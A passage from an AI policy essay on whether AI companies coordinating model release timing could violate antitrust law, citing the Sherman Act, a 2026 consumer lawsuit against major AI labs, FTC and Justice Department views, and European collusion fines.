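This was an easier case than an AI release. The chip companies gained nothing by publishing first, and attackers would have used the flaws against all their customers, whereas an AI company that launches early can sell the product. The case is most useful as a guide to coordinated warnings about a model's abilities, where competitors share an interest in letting defenders prepare. It suggests that such warnings can stay secret for months, and that companies left to choose the recipients will think of their suppliers and customers before governments.

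### When an agreed date is illegal

The chip companies were coordinating repairs, but competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers lose something if companies agree to hold back the best product.

In 1969 the US Justice Department alleged that American carmakers had conspired to hold back competition over pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install devices only on common dates. The companies settled without admitting it. An AI company facing a similar accusation over synchronised release could reply that its delay protects the public, whereas the carmakers' delay allegedly left the public with dirtier air. A court might find that persuasive, but the company would have to defend the agreement first.

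A court may soon test that argument. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety discussions would need a narrow legal waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead.

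The lawsuit does not allege that the safety concerns are false. Its weakness may be the difficulty of proving that the companies agreed to anything definite, since they kept launching models throughout the autumn. A signed, dated timetable would give a later plaintiff that proof.

Officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust work, invited companies with specific concerns to a meeting. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

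Whether antitrust law allows AI companies to coordinate depends on what they coordinate. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured businesses that they could share technical information about cyber threats. By the same reasoning, AI companies could probably warn each other about a dangerous capability or a way around a safeguard. But the statement did not cover prices, output or strategic plans, and Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement before they act on it.

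Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting companies legal protection in return for releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give developers an American alternative to Chinese models. It would also increase the number of models that nobody can withdraw, so the evaluations would have to be very good.

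A law that set the waiting period would avoid most of these antitrust problems, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need its competitors' agreement. An informal request from officials would give companies much weaker protection. An American law would protect them only in the United States, so companies that wanted the same release timetable in Europe would need European officials to accept it as well. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit the development of cleaner diesel technology.
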